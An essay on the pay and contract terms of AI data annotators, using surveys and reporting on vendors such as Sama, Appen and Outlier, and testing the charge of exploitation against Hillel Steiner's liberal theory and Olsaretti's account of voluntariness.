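# Are AI data annotators exploited? Hillel Steiner's test applied to their contracts

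## What annotators do, what they sign and what they are paid

Data annotators label data, and rate and correct what AI models produce, so that companies can train and test their models. Most never deal with the developer, the company that trains the model and pays for the labels. They work for or through a vendor, an outsourcing firm or online platform that resells their work. Nobody has a reliable count of annotators. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, estimates that there are "likely tens of thousands" whose work goes to the companies that build the large general models. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, a 2025 AFP report published in Dawn, refers to millions, counting everyone who feeds data to AI of any kind.

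Journalists and trade unions often call data annotation exploitative. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner uses the word in a narrow sense. For him, an exchange is exploitative when both parties enter it voluntarily, the things they exchange are unequal in value, both would still make the exchange if the values were equal, and the inequality traces back to a violation of somebody's rights. Applying this definition to an annotator's contract requires knowing what she hands over, to whom, on what terms and for how much.

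### Labelling and rating

Labelling means attaching a description to a piece of data. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP about a job in which annotators zoomed in on dead people's wounds in crime-scene photographs and outlined them, to help train a model to write autopsy reports. During training, the model predicts an outline for each photograph, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's outline and adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce the difference. After enough photographs, the model can mark wounds in pictures that no annotator has labelled. Models for self-driving cars are trained the same way, with pedestrians and trees outlined instead of wounds.

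In preference rating, the annotator sees a question and two or more replies from a model, and picks the better one. An annotator in India who worked for the platform Outlier told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that the task was roughly to analyse, validate and compare two answers. For example, the question might be how to get red wine out of a wool coat. One reply is short and correct, while the other is longer and friendlier but recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The annotator picks the short one and may have to write a line explaining why.

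No developer can ask a human about every reply its chatbot might give, so it uses the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any reply a score, r. In the standard recipe a formula ties scores to choices. The chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, an annotator has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score high. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A single click contributes almost nothing to it, so the developer pays for many thousands of clicks and for annotators to make them consistently.

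### From the developer to the annotator

Developers seldom hire annotators themselves. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has said that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who pick preferred outputs for it, grade others against a range of criteria and probe the model for safety flaws. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, quotes the statement. In March 2026 Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The true total of vendors is probably higher, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

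Several companies can stand between an annotator and the company that uses the work. Microsoft runs a system called UHRS, on which people do small tasks that improve its AI models, but they reach it by registering with a vendor such as Clickworker or Appen, which handles accounts and payment. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), an Egyptian annotator describes how the pay arrives. The money goes from UHRS to Clickworker, which holds it for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. At the start of the following month it moves to a post-office card, because the banks the annotator had contacted no longer dealt with PayPal.

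Many American annotators work on Google's Gemini models through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. AWU-CWA and TechEquity counted at least seven staffing firms under GlobalLogic, each employing part of the same workforce. The Nation (2025) reported that an annotator hired through one of these agencies made only about two-thirds of a colleague's wage after the agency took its cut.

Vendors depend on a few large clients, who can take their work elsewhere. A single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, according to Silva's figures. American annotators who worked for the vendor Appen on Google's model won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and a union campaign. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which then provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and said it would move the work to new suppliers to improve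 efficiency.

### Three kinds of contract

Outsourcing firms employ annotators, usually in an office, and pay them a monthly wage. Researchers know most about Sama, a San Francisco company with centres in Kenya and Uganda. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) interviewed 46 of its annotators and managers in April and May 2023. The company arranged most of the interviews, so the researchers also found current and former staff on their own and compared the accounts. Senior managers said that most employees might have yearly contracts, but most of the annotators reported contracts of one or three months, and some had one-week contracts. When a project wound down, Sama put people "on the bench". They were first in line for the next project but earned nothing until it arrived, sometimes for months. The working day ran from eight to six with an hour of breaks, and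 software logged when a keyboard was idle. Annotators who missed their targets sometimes had to work an extra hour or a Saturday shift without pay.

On a platform, the annotator is a freelancer. She opens an account, accepts the platform's conditions and takes tasks from a list when any are available. She has no required hours and no guarantee of work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk established this model in 2005, and Clickworker and Scale AI's Remotasks broadly follow it. In the United States, freelancers classed as independent contractors have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation insurance. Scale AI told SOMO that people on Remotasks "choose when and how much they work", that it pays them by the task, and that it has guardrails to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

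In the third arrangement, platforms hire specialists by the hour. As models improved, developers came to need people who could tell a sound legal argument or a correct proof from one that was only plausible. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists whom firms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruit for OpenAI, Meta and others. Some have been laid off, and some do the work on top of a full-time job. By Bianet's account, even those with the best credentials are expendable. In a typical listing from December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour for remote contract work to a geophysicist who will design and review tests of how well AI models interpret mineral-exploration data.

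These forms overlap in practice. Many American annotators are on a vendor's payroll but work from home, as freelancers do. Of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 45 per cent were part-time employees, 36 per cent were full-time and 19 per cent were independent contractors.

### Terms that recur

Vendors pay by the task, the hour or the month, but an hourly rate can in effect be a rate per task. An annotator who reviews YouTube videos for Google through the vendor Telus said that each task has an estimated time. If the estimate is five minutes and the review takes ten, Telus pays for five, and a video can run for three hours. A former Outlier annotator said that on some projects a task expired when its time ran out, and the annotator got nothing for it. One such task gave annotators two hours to make a chatbot misbehave, and those who failed were not paid for that time.

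Unpaid time lowers the real wage below the quoted one more than any other term. In the American survey, 66 per cent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 per cent spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent were paid for this time. Training was unpaid for 26 per cent of all respondents and 56 per cent of the independent contractors. Qualification tests, which an annotator may pass without receiving the work, were unpaid for 53 per cent. For platforms in poorer countries, AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study whose respondents worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid.

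An annotator's real hourly wage is the quoted rate multiplied by paid hours and divided by all hours, paid and unpaid. With the 2022 study's proportions, a quoted $2 an hour becomes $1.30. An American on the survey's median wage of $15 and median week of 29 paid hours, who also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, earns $11.76 an hour. Only 22 of the American respondents had ever calculated this for themselves, and 73 per cent of those 22 believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

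Freelancers carry the further risk that the client turns down finished work. On crowdwork platforms, Silva writes, the annotator gets her fee only if the client evaluates the task positively. Several people told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a rejection often comes without a reason, which leaves them unable to do better next time. (Vendors that withhold pay already earned, or that conceal what a task will contain, raise separate questions about deception.)

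Nearly all annotators sign a confidentiality agreement. Some of the demand for these agreements comes from developers. Amazon says in its promotional material that it screens the vendors it recommends to its cloud customers for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign such agreements. Annotators who have signed one cannot describe the job in any detail to their next employer. One annotator who works on Google projects through an agency said that this "hurts resumes".

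The vendor can also end the arrangement quickly. At Sama it could let a one-month contract lapse. On platforms it suspends the account, often through an automatic flag. Of the American respondents, 31 per cent had been through a suspension, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid during it. One Outlier annotator waited three months and received only template emails until a friendly manager got the account restored. Median tenure in the American sample was one year.

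### Pay

Figures for what annotators earn come from two kinds of source that are hard to combine. Researchers and reporters ask small or self-selected samples of annotators about their income. For better-paid work, AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, collects advertised rates from vendors' listings every hour. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives the overall median, and its *The AI Training Rate Card* breaks the rates down by platform and field.

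| Who and where | When | Sample and method | Pay in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform freelancers, Egypt | 2025 | Survey, about 700 people, average (Raymond and colleagues) | 1.22 an hour; 58.76 a month |
| One freelancer on five platforms, Colombia | 2025 | Press interview (Dawn) | 0.05 to 0.25 a task |
| Sama employees, Kenya | 2023 | One payslip and two interviews, base pay (Muldoon and colleagues) | 146 to 205 a month |
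| Sama employees, Uganda | 2023 | Interviews, lowest pay scale, base pay (Muldoon and colleagues) | 167 to 215 a month |
| Vendors' annotators, United States | April to July 2025 | Survey, 160 people, median (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | 15 an hour |
| Experts on Outlier | 2025 | Advertised rates (Dawn) | 30 to 50 an hour |
| All kinds of AI training work, many countries | December 2026 | 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms (AITraining.jobs) | Median 50 an hour; typically 35 to 150 |
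| Law, medicine and finance, many countries | December 2026 | Median advertised rate on each platform (AITraining.jobs) | From 12 (Welo Data) to 300 (Surge AI) an hour |

The Egyptian respondents' average monthly earnings were well under half the country's minimum wage of about $147 a month, but they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and nearly half had another job. Their average hourly earnings were slightly above the Egyptian average, which Raymond and colleagues put at $1.01. Almost half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4 per cent had made more than $300. The survey covered anyone doing small online tasks, including people paid to watch videos or like posts, so it is a rough guide to annotation itself.

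Sama's Kenyan payslip of $173 a month comes to about 89 cents an hour before bonuses, assuming nine working hours a day and five days a week. The monthly pay was below Sama's own estimate of a living wage in Kenya, about $201, although a senior manager said that bonuses and benefits made up the difference. Another manager said Sama paid 10 to 15 per cent more than comparable firms in the region, and annotators who had worked elsewhere agreed that it was one of the better employers.

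In the American survey, full-time employees and independent contractors had similar median pay, at $21 and $20.50 an hour, while part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which may well have attracted discontented workers, but most of the gap between their $15 and the job board's median of $50 probably comes from what each figure measures. The job board's median counts each posting once, whether it is for one worker or a thousand. Many postings are also for specialists, and advertised rates don't account for time spent waiting. The $50 shows what vendors were offering for new work in December 2026, but it is a poor estimate of what the typical annotator takes home.

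Sources conflict on the pay for some of the lowest-paid work. AFP reported that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

Geography explains much of the spread in pay. An Egyptian respondent complained that tasks paying $20 there pay $450 abroad, though this is one person's unchecked impression. But pay also varies widely within one country. AITraining.jobs compared platforms across ten kinds of work, counting only jobs open to people living in the United States. In the typical kind, the highest-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the lowest. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. Some of that gap must reflect differences in seniority that a job board's categories are too coarse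 to capture.

### OpenAI and Sama, 2021–2022

The most frequently cited price in this trade dates from late 2021, when OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label passages of text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023) published the terms in TIME, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, after reading hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewing four Sama employees. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text, which it built into ChatGPT to catch bad replies before they reached the user.

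OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so the whole sum would have bought about 16,000 hours of work. About three dozen people did the labelling. Most were junior annotators, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of around $70 because of the explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. Over nine-hour shifts, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The senior annotators who checked their work could earn up to $2 an hour. The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

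Sama contested some of this. It said annotators earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the workload was 70 passages a shift, while annotators had said 150 to 250. Its spokesperson added that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders as well as the annotators' wages. On Perrigo's figures, that leaves $10.50 to $11.18 of each billed hour for those other costs, tax and any profit. In 2024, annotators told the American broadcaster CBS that they earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, according to the transcript in Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, and Sama called the wage fair for the region.

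Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned. It said that OpenAI had sent instructions for a separate image project which covered illegal material; OpenAI called this a miscommunication. When Muldoon and colleagues visited in 2023, they saw a Kenyan payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings. This was 13 per cent more than the junior annotators' 21,000, but worth almost exactly the same in dollars because the shilling had fallen. A single payslip is weak evidence of a trend. After the researchers presented their first results to Sama, the company made what they call numerous changes, so some details of their description of its contracts may be out of date.

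Other parts of the trade have changed. Appen told SOMO that its new rates guarantee every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Developers now pay for a tier of specialists that reporting in 2022 barely mentioned. Kenyan annotators have founded the Data Labelers Association, which had 800 members by October 2025 and campaigns for better pay and against strict confidentiality agreements. Pay for ordinary labelling in Kenya seems to have risen little, though. Koebler (2026) met annotators in Nairobi early that year and wrote in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that they often earn just a few dollars a day.

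### What annotators value in the work

Money is the main motive for annotators almost everywhere. In Egypt, 83 per cent of respondents gave financial necessity as their main motive, and three out of four depended on the platforms to pay their bills. The wish to work from home also ranked high.

American annotators told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they liked working remotely and setting their own hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. For some, the alternative is no job. Thirty-four per cent of respondents reported a disability, and others were looking after children or had an illness that ruled out a workplace. One moved to online work because they had caught Covid three times at an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. People also mentioned friendships with colleagues they knew only online, and some took pride in getting good at judging the accuracy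 and tone of a model's answers.

Sama attracted annotators by offering formal jobs in places with few of them. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomised trial, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2017 to 2020, in which people who received training and a job with the company earned 40 per cent more on average over three years than those who did not. Annotators said the wage had let them study, clear debts, buy small assets and support parents and siblings, and many thought the office and communication skills would be useful elsewhere. Others said they could barely live on the wage and took out loans to reach the end of the month. One annotator, who had spent two years on the street before joining Sama, was glad to work there but would have left without hesitation for anything better.

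## How Steiner's test sorts transfers

The annotator who joined Sama after two years on the street chose the job and was glad to have it. Sama gained too, because it could sell the labels. Anyone who says Sama exploited this annotator has to explain how a deal can wrong a person who agreed to it and benefited from it.

Philosophers call this the paradox of exploitation. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, sets it out as three claims that cannot all be true: both parties consent to some deals and are better off by their own lights; some of those deals are impermissible; and no deal is impermissible if both parties consent to it and gain from it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* builds the puzzle from the buyer's freedom to stay away. Applied to annotation, suppose a developer does nothing wrong if it buys no labels in Kenya and leaves people there with whatever other work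 they can find. If it offers them $2 an hour instead, those who accept prefer this to their other options. It would be odd if the developer wronged them by offering more than it had to.

Steiner published his solution in *A Liberal Theory of Exploitation* in 1984 and defended it for decades. He made the problem as hard as he could by starting from a very sparse kind of liberalism. On this view, people have a few basic rights, all forms of ownership, and may do as they like with what they own. It includes no view about what people need or what a good life is. In *Exploitation Takes Time* (2010), Steiner explains the point of such rights with the example of his own latest pay rise. If everyone agreed whether the money should go to a charity, the tax office or his bank account, nobody would need to ask who had a right to it. People need rules about who decides because they disagree about such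 things.

A liberal of this kind cannot use the best-known explanations of what is wrong with a low wage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) describes several. Marx thought that the value of a thing depends on the labour needed to make it, so a worker might produce the value of her wage by noon and spend the afternoon producing value for her employer for nothing in return. Ruth Sample, a contemporary philosopher, holds that an employer who treats someone's unmet basic needs as a chance for profit fails to respect her. Steiner's liberal has neither the objective measure of value that Marx's explanation needs nor the account of what human beings require that Sample's needs.

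For this liberal, as for most modern economists, the value of a thing depends on what people would give for it. In the encyclopedia's example, the seller of an old television would accept $50 or more, the buyer would pay up to $100, and they agree on $75. Each is $25 better off, and neither has misjudged the television's worth, because it has no value beyond what people would give for it. In *Free markets and exploitation*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Steiner explains why this view of value makes exploitation hard to account for. An exploitative deal is supposed to be one in which the items differ in value, but if value is just what people will pay, it is unclear why a rational person would ever accept less for something than she thinks it is worth.

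Steiner argues that voluntary deals can be exploitative even on libertarian premises, though many libertarians conclude otherwise. He does not recommend banning such deals. Steiner (2013) argues in *Liberalism, neutrality and exploitation* that a liberal who is neutral about the good life cannot support intervention in commercial transactions, but can still identify some of them as exploitative and redress them by other means.

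### Five kinds of transfer

Steiner compares exploitation with other ways that goods, money or services pass between people. He classifies each transfer by whether things pass in one direction or both, whether both parties act voluntarily, and whether the things are equal in value. In the table, X is an arbitrary unit of value.

| Transfer | One party hands over | The other hands over | Do both act voluntarily? | Equal in value? |
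|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 5X | Nothing | Yes | Does not arise |
| Benefit | 5X | 3X | Yes | No |
| Exchange | 5X | 5X | Yes | Yes |
| Exploitation | 5X | 3X | Yes | No |
| Theft | 5X | Nothing | No | Does not arise |

"Exchange" here covers only voluntary two-way transfers of equal value, although Steiner uses the word more loosely in his later work. A transfer counts as voluntary only if both parties act voluntarily, which excludes robbery, where only the robber does.

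The three dimensions distinguish the five types of transfer from one another, except that benefit and exploitation are the same on all three. Direction separates donation and theft from benefit, exchange and exploitation. Consent separates donation from theft, and equality separates exchange from both benefit and exploitation.

The list has no name for a trade in which both parties hand something over and one of them is forced to. Suppose a gang makes a woman label images at gunpoint and pays her $2 an hour. Her case doesn't fit the row for theft, because each side gives something, or the row for exploitation, because she doesn't act voluntarily. Ferguson points out that Steiner leaves out such cases by convention. The paradox concerns deals that people agree to and gain from, and the wrong in forced labour is clear without a theory.

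### Benefit and exploitation

A benefit, in Steiner's sense, is a lopsided deal that at least one party wants to be lopsided. In his 2010 essay, people give a charity a week's work and each receive a cheap ballpoint pen. The pen is worth far less than the work, and everyone involved wants it that way. Giving each helper a hundred pens would defeat the purpose, because she wants the charity to gain, just as someone who does the week's work for nothing does.

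Ferguson gives the example of a charity dinner at $1,000 a seat. The guests don't think the food is worth $1,000, so they are paying for a meal and also making a gift. If the cook improved the meal until it was worth $1,000 to them, a guest who came in order to make a gift would no longer have a reason to come, because the charity would only be selling him a dinner.

Steiner turns this into a general criterion for deals in which one party hands over something worth more than what it receives, such as 5X for 3X. If that party would refuse the same deal at equal values, the original deal was a benefit. In an exploitation, both parties would still go ahead. For example, a man who sells his car for too little does not want to give the buyer the difference as a gift, and would gladly take the full amount.

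To make the values equal, the organisers of the dinner could improve the meal or cut the price. Similarly, a vendor could pay an annotator more for the same hour or ask for less work for the same money. With Steiner's numbers, the second option would mean three-fifths of the work, or 36 minutes of the hour. An annotator who works for the money would welcome either change. The charity helper would find both pointless, since a few minutes' work in return for a pen helps nobody.

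Ferguson thinks there is a simpler way to tell benefits apart. He breaks the dinner down into an exchange, $30 for a meal, and a donation of $970. Once the donation is set aside, an ordinary exchange is left, and it needs no category of its own. The same arithmetic works for annotation. A specialist who normally charges $40 an hour might rate replies for a medical charity at $15. On Ferguson's reading, she sells the charity $15 worth of work each hour and gives it another $25 worth. (He also has a deeper objection to Steiner's criterion, involving people who would not have been looking for work at all if nobody had violated their rights.)

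Steiner's test classifies a transfer by what the parties want, which can't be known from the price alone. The same contract could be a benefit for one person and a different kind of transfer for her neighbour.

### A $2 annotator and an unpaid volunteer

In an invented case, an annotator ranks chatbot replies for $2 an hour, while her neighbour spends her evenings labelling pictures of galaxies for astronomers without pay. Both women make one choice after another on a screen, and engineers can train a model on those choices. If dull, repetitive work for little money were enough for exploitation, the volunteer would be the more exploited of the two, since she earns nothing.

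Steiner's table separates donations from benefits. A volunteer who freely labels data for astronomers and gets nothing back makes a donation. If the astronomers send her a ballpoint pen as thanks, the transfer becomes two-way and unequal, and it counts as a benefit provided she would not want them to pay her the full value of her work. She might feel that a wage would turn a hobby into a job, or that the astronomers should spend the money on a better telescope.

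Suppose instead that the woman had hoped for paid work, found none, and labelled galaxies for a pen because that was the best option available. She would accept a wage at once. Steiner's test would no longer group her with the charity helpers, even though her labels and her pen are the same. Her preference for a wage rules out one innocent explanation for the unequal deal, that she wanted it to be unequal, but it doesn't show that the astronomers exploit her.

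The $2 annotator's case is two-way, because she gives the vendor her rankings and receives money. We can assume for now that she agrees to the work voluntarily. She does not want to make a gift to a technology company. Real annotators seem to resemble her in this, since most of them work mainly for the money. The Americans took pride in judging a model's answers, but no one has reported that they wanted to be paid less for it. A few annotators may want to subsidise the developer, perhaps because they believe in its mission, but benefit is ruled out for nearly everyone else.

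That leaves exchange and exploitation. We can't conclude that the annotator is exploited just because she would accept more than $2 and, unlike the charity diner, would not turn down equal value.

But almost every seller would accept more. The man who sold his old television for $75 would have taken $50, and he would have been happy to get $85. The geophysicist whom Mercor offers $90 an hour would presumably accept $100. Likewise, the person who bought the television would rather have paid $60. If a willingness to accept better terms proved exploitation, the buyer and the seller would each have exploited the other in a single sale, and so would the parties to nearly every other deal.

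Steiner's criterion doesn't classify a transfer as exploitation just because the annotator would take more money. He applies it only to transfers that are already unequal. He asks whether she and the buyer would both still deal if the values were equal, which makes sense only if they are unequal now. If $2 is the full value of her hour, the transfer is an exchange, even if she would also take $3. The criterion can show that a deal isn't a benefit only once the deal has been shown to be unequal by other means.

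The requirement that the two parties would have dealt at equal value applies to the buyer as well as the worker. Suppose that equal value would be $5 an hour and that the vendor would abandon the project rather than pay more than $4. Then the two would not have dealt at equal value, and the deal fails Steiner's criterion as he first stated it, though some of his later examples relax this requirement. Applying the criterion therefore requires knowing both what the annotator would accept and what the work is worth to the buyer, and a vendor's accounts are harder to obtain than an annotator's opinion of her wage.

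### What made the price low

Steiner says that in an exploitation, one party gives something of greater value than it receives, but what it gives "need not have been" of greater value. He then has to explain why the exchange was unequal.

Steiner reasons that a self-interested seller takes the best offer she can get. If the annotator accepted $2 for an hour that was worth more, then nobody was offering her more at the time. The deal itself didn't require the low price, since by assumption she and the buyer would both have traded at equal value. So some circumstance that could have been otherwise must have kept the price down. Steiner claims that this circumstance is a rights violation, an interference with what somebody is entitled to control.

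Steiner's simplest example involves a robbery. Someone would pay you $100 for an item, but before he can buy it, a thief takes some of his money, leaving him able to afford at most $80. You sell the item to another buyer for $90. You both agreed to the sale, and she had nothing to do with the theft. But you have $10 less than you would have had without the theft, and Steiner says she has exploited you by that amount.

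This also explains how a liberal who doesn't believe in objective value can call two values unequal. David Miller, another political philosopher, had objected that Steiner needed a standard value to compare the price with. Ferguson replies that Steiner compares what people actually traded with what they would have traded without the rights violation. In the example, the theft explains why the seller got only $90, and it is also the reason for treating $100 as the amount she should have got.

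Ferguson condenses the test into four conditions, which apply to any voluntary two-way transfer. Put in terms of a worker and a buyer, they are:

1. Somewhere in the history that led to the deal, someone violated a property right, and nobody has put it right.
2. There is an alternative deal between the same worker and buyer from which that violation is absent.
3. The worker prefers the alternative deal.
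4. The buyer prefers the actual one.

For the $2 annotator, the third and fourth conditions are easy to satisfy once there is an alternative deal at a higher wage, because she would prefer that wage and the vendor would prefer to keep paying $2. The first two conditions are harder, because they concern events that her contract doesn't mention and that may have happened years before she opened her account.

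The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a $2 wage. In one version, an employer can hire a labourer at $2 an hour only because he, or someone else, has unjustly deprived the labourer of other work. On Steiner's account, that is exploitation. In the other version, the wage is also $2, but because the labourer's skills are worth little to anyone or because a great many other people are looking for work. Nobody has wronged the labourer, so there is no exploitation. Similarly, ranking chatbot replies might pay the annotator $2 where she lives because thousands of people can do it and few firms want it done, or because someone has unlawfully kept out a firm that would have paid $4. A researcher could not tell which explanation was true by reading her contract and timing her work.

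On Steiner's account, exploitation differs from theft, though both involve a rights violation. A robber takes what belongs to his victim, and the robbery itself is the violation. In *Exploitation Takes Time*, Steiner stresses that exploited people do not own what their exploiters gain or withhold. The annotator in the second history never had the other $2, so she cannot say that the vendor took it from her, as she could if it refused to pay for hours she had already worked. Her complaint is that she would have had it if no one had interfered with the firm that was kept out.

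Steiner resolves the paradox by rejecting its third claim. Consent and mutual gain are not enough to make a deal permissible, because a deal can meet both conditions and still pass on the effects of an injustice. The annotator is better off at $2 than with no work, but she can still be worse off than she would have been if everyone had respected each other's rights.

Perhaps rights violations should not be the only thing that counts. If illness rather than a thief had kept the higher bidder away, the seller would still have lost the same $10. Steiner has to treat the two cases differently, because rights are the only moral considerations his liberal recognises. This distinction sometimes matches ordinary judgement. The encyclopedia describes a woman who pays more than usual for a sandwich because she is hungry. The higher price seems fair if she left her lunch at home but unfair if somebody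 stole it, although she is equally hungry in both cases.

In other cases Steiner's answer is harder to accept. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Steiner can call this sale exploitation if pirates stole the captain's own anchor, but not if a storm carried it off, because then nobody has violated the captain's rights. Yet the merchant behaves the same way in both cases, and many people would say that he takes advantage of the captain in both.

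People who agree that exploitation requires a rights violation can still disagree about who is exploited. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends sweatshops, argues that paying the poor nothing violates none of their rights, so paying them something cannot violate their rights either. Ferguson replies on Steiner's behalf that if past injustices have weakened a worker's bargaining position, she is entitled to the terms she would have had without them. Her wage should therefore be compared with those terms rather than with no pay, and a small wage may fall short of them. But Ferguson also accepts that if no such injustice weakened her position, a sweatshop contract that leaves her poor does not exploit her.

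## Whether poverty makes an annotator's consent unfree

Under Steiner's definition, a deal can be exploitative only if it is voluntary. An annotator who accepts $2 an hour does so without being threatened, but if she would otherwise go hungry, many people would hesitate to call her choice free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas thought that people often borrow at interest because they have to, and that their consent is therefore not fully voluntary. If the same is true of annotators, Steiner's definition leaves out the people who seem most obviously exploited.

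### Liberty, offers and threats

In his 1994 book on justice, *An Essay on Rights*, Steiner defends a purely negative idea of liberty. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* quotes his definition that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's act makes it impossible. By this definition, a jailer who locks a cell makes the prisoner unfree to leave, but a flood that closes the only road out of a village doesn't make the villagers unfree to leave, because nobody caused the flood.

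Poverty does take away some of people's liberty on this definition. An annotator with no money is unfree to carry food out of a shop, because the owner would stop her. But she is free to turn down a job rating chatbot replies, since nobody will prevent her from refusing, however badly she and her children fare as a result.

Steiner also coined the word "throffer", for an offer joined to a threat. He tells offers, threats and throffers apart by comparing the results of accepting and refusing with what would normally happen without the proposal. Suppose an annotator normally earns $170 a month, and her vendor wants to move her to a project full of violent text. The vendor could make her an offer, a threat or a throffer.

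| Proposal | Her month if she joins | Her month if she refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $240 | $170 | $70 |
| Threat | $170 | $100 | $70 |
| Throffer | $205 | $135 | $70 |

The offer makes joining better than her normal month and leaves refusing unchanged. The threat makes refusing worse and leaves joining no better than her normal month, while the throffer makes joining better and refusing worse. In all three cases she is $70 better off if she joins than if she refuses. If every dollar matters equally to her, she has an equally strong reason to join in each case.

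Steiner argues that neither the threat nor the offer reduces her liberty, although most people would say that only the threat does. Each proposal influences her by making joining more attractive than refusing, and neither makes refusal impossible. If a threat took away her liberty by giving her something to lose by refusing, a generous offer would too, since she would lose out on $70 by refusing it. Threatening someone may still be wrong, but not because it makes her unfree to refuse.

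Whether these figures amount to a threat or an offer also depends on what counts as normal. If the vendor usually keeps its annotators on at $170, then leaving those who refuse with $100 is a threat. If an annotator's contract was about to lapse anyway, and she would have had to live on $100 from other work, then $170 for joining is an offer. With one-month contracts like those at Sama, it can be hard to tell which case applies.

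Consent requires more than liberty in this sense. By Steiner's definition, someone who hands her wallet to a gunman was free to refuse and be shot, yet Steiner classes robbery as involuntary. The natural explanation for a theorist of rights is that a deal is involuntary if one party secures it by threatening to violate the other's rights. The gunman makes such a threat because he has no right to shoot, but a vendor that would otherwise leave the annotator alone does not.

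Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, proposed a broader rule in 1974. When other people's actions limit someone's options, he held, whether her choice is voluntary depends on whether they had a right to act as they did. Steiner could not take over this rule as it stands. It would make the $90 sale after the robbery involuntary, because a thief removed the seller's better option, and Steiner would lose his standard case of exploitation. He needs a narrower rule, about how the worker and the buyer treat each other. (Some annotators do face threats or lies, but poverty alone involves neither.)

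Steiner refused in 1984 to define exploitation as a point on a scale of voluntariness between gifts and robbery, and the rest of his theory gives him good grounds. The pressure on a person can vary independently of whether the exchange is equal. A woman whose rent is due may readily accept a job that pays the full value of her work, while a man in no hurry may sell his car for too little. To place people on the scale, Steiner would also have to measure how bad their alternatives are, and the liberal he describes has no account of human needs to measure them with. Besides, if exploited people were partly forced, there would be less of a paradox to solve.

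On Steiner's account, an annotator who accepts $2 an hour because her other options are worse does consent. He counts a case as exploitation only if the worker consents, and would otherwise class it with forced labour.

### Olsaretti on unacceptable alternatives

*The free market, force and choice*, by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti (2004), argues that libertarians confuse freedom with voluntariness, and that people who have options can still choose involuntarily. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells her two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but stays because she would die crossing it. She is free to leave because nobody prevents her, yet she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a fence that nobody can get through. She is unfree to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence isn't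 her reason for staying.

For Olsaretti, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes all her alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that "unacceptable" is judged by an objective standard. Going without food, water or shelter would fall below it. In Colburn's example, a man who regards champagne as the only acceptable drink still drinks it voluntarily, because his standard is absurd.

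But a person's beliefs about her options matter. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. It is empty, so she could safely have refused, but her choice is still non-voluntary. A second manager thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. The gun is in fact loaded, but she acts voluntarily because she isn't acting out of fear. Similarly, an annotator who wrongly believes there is no other work in her city may take a job non-voluntarily.

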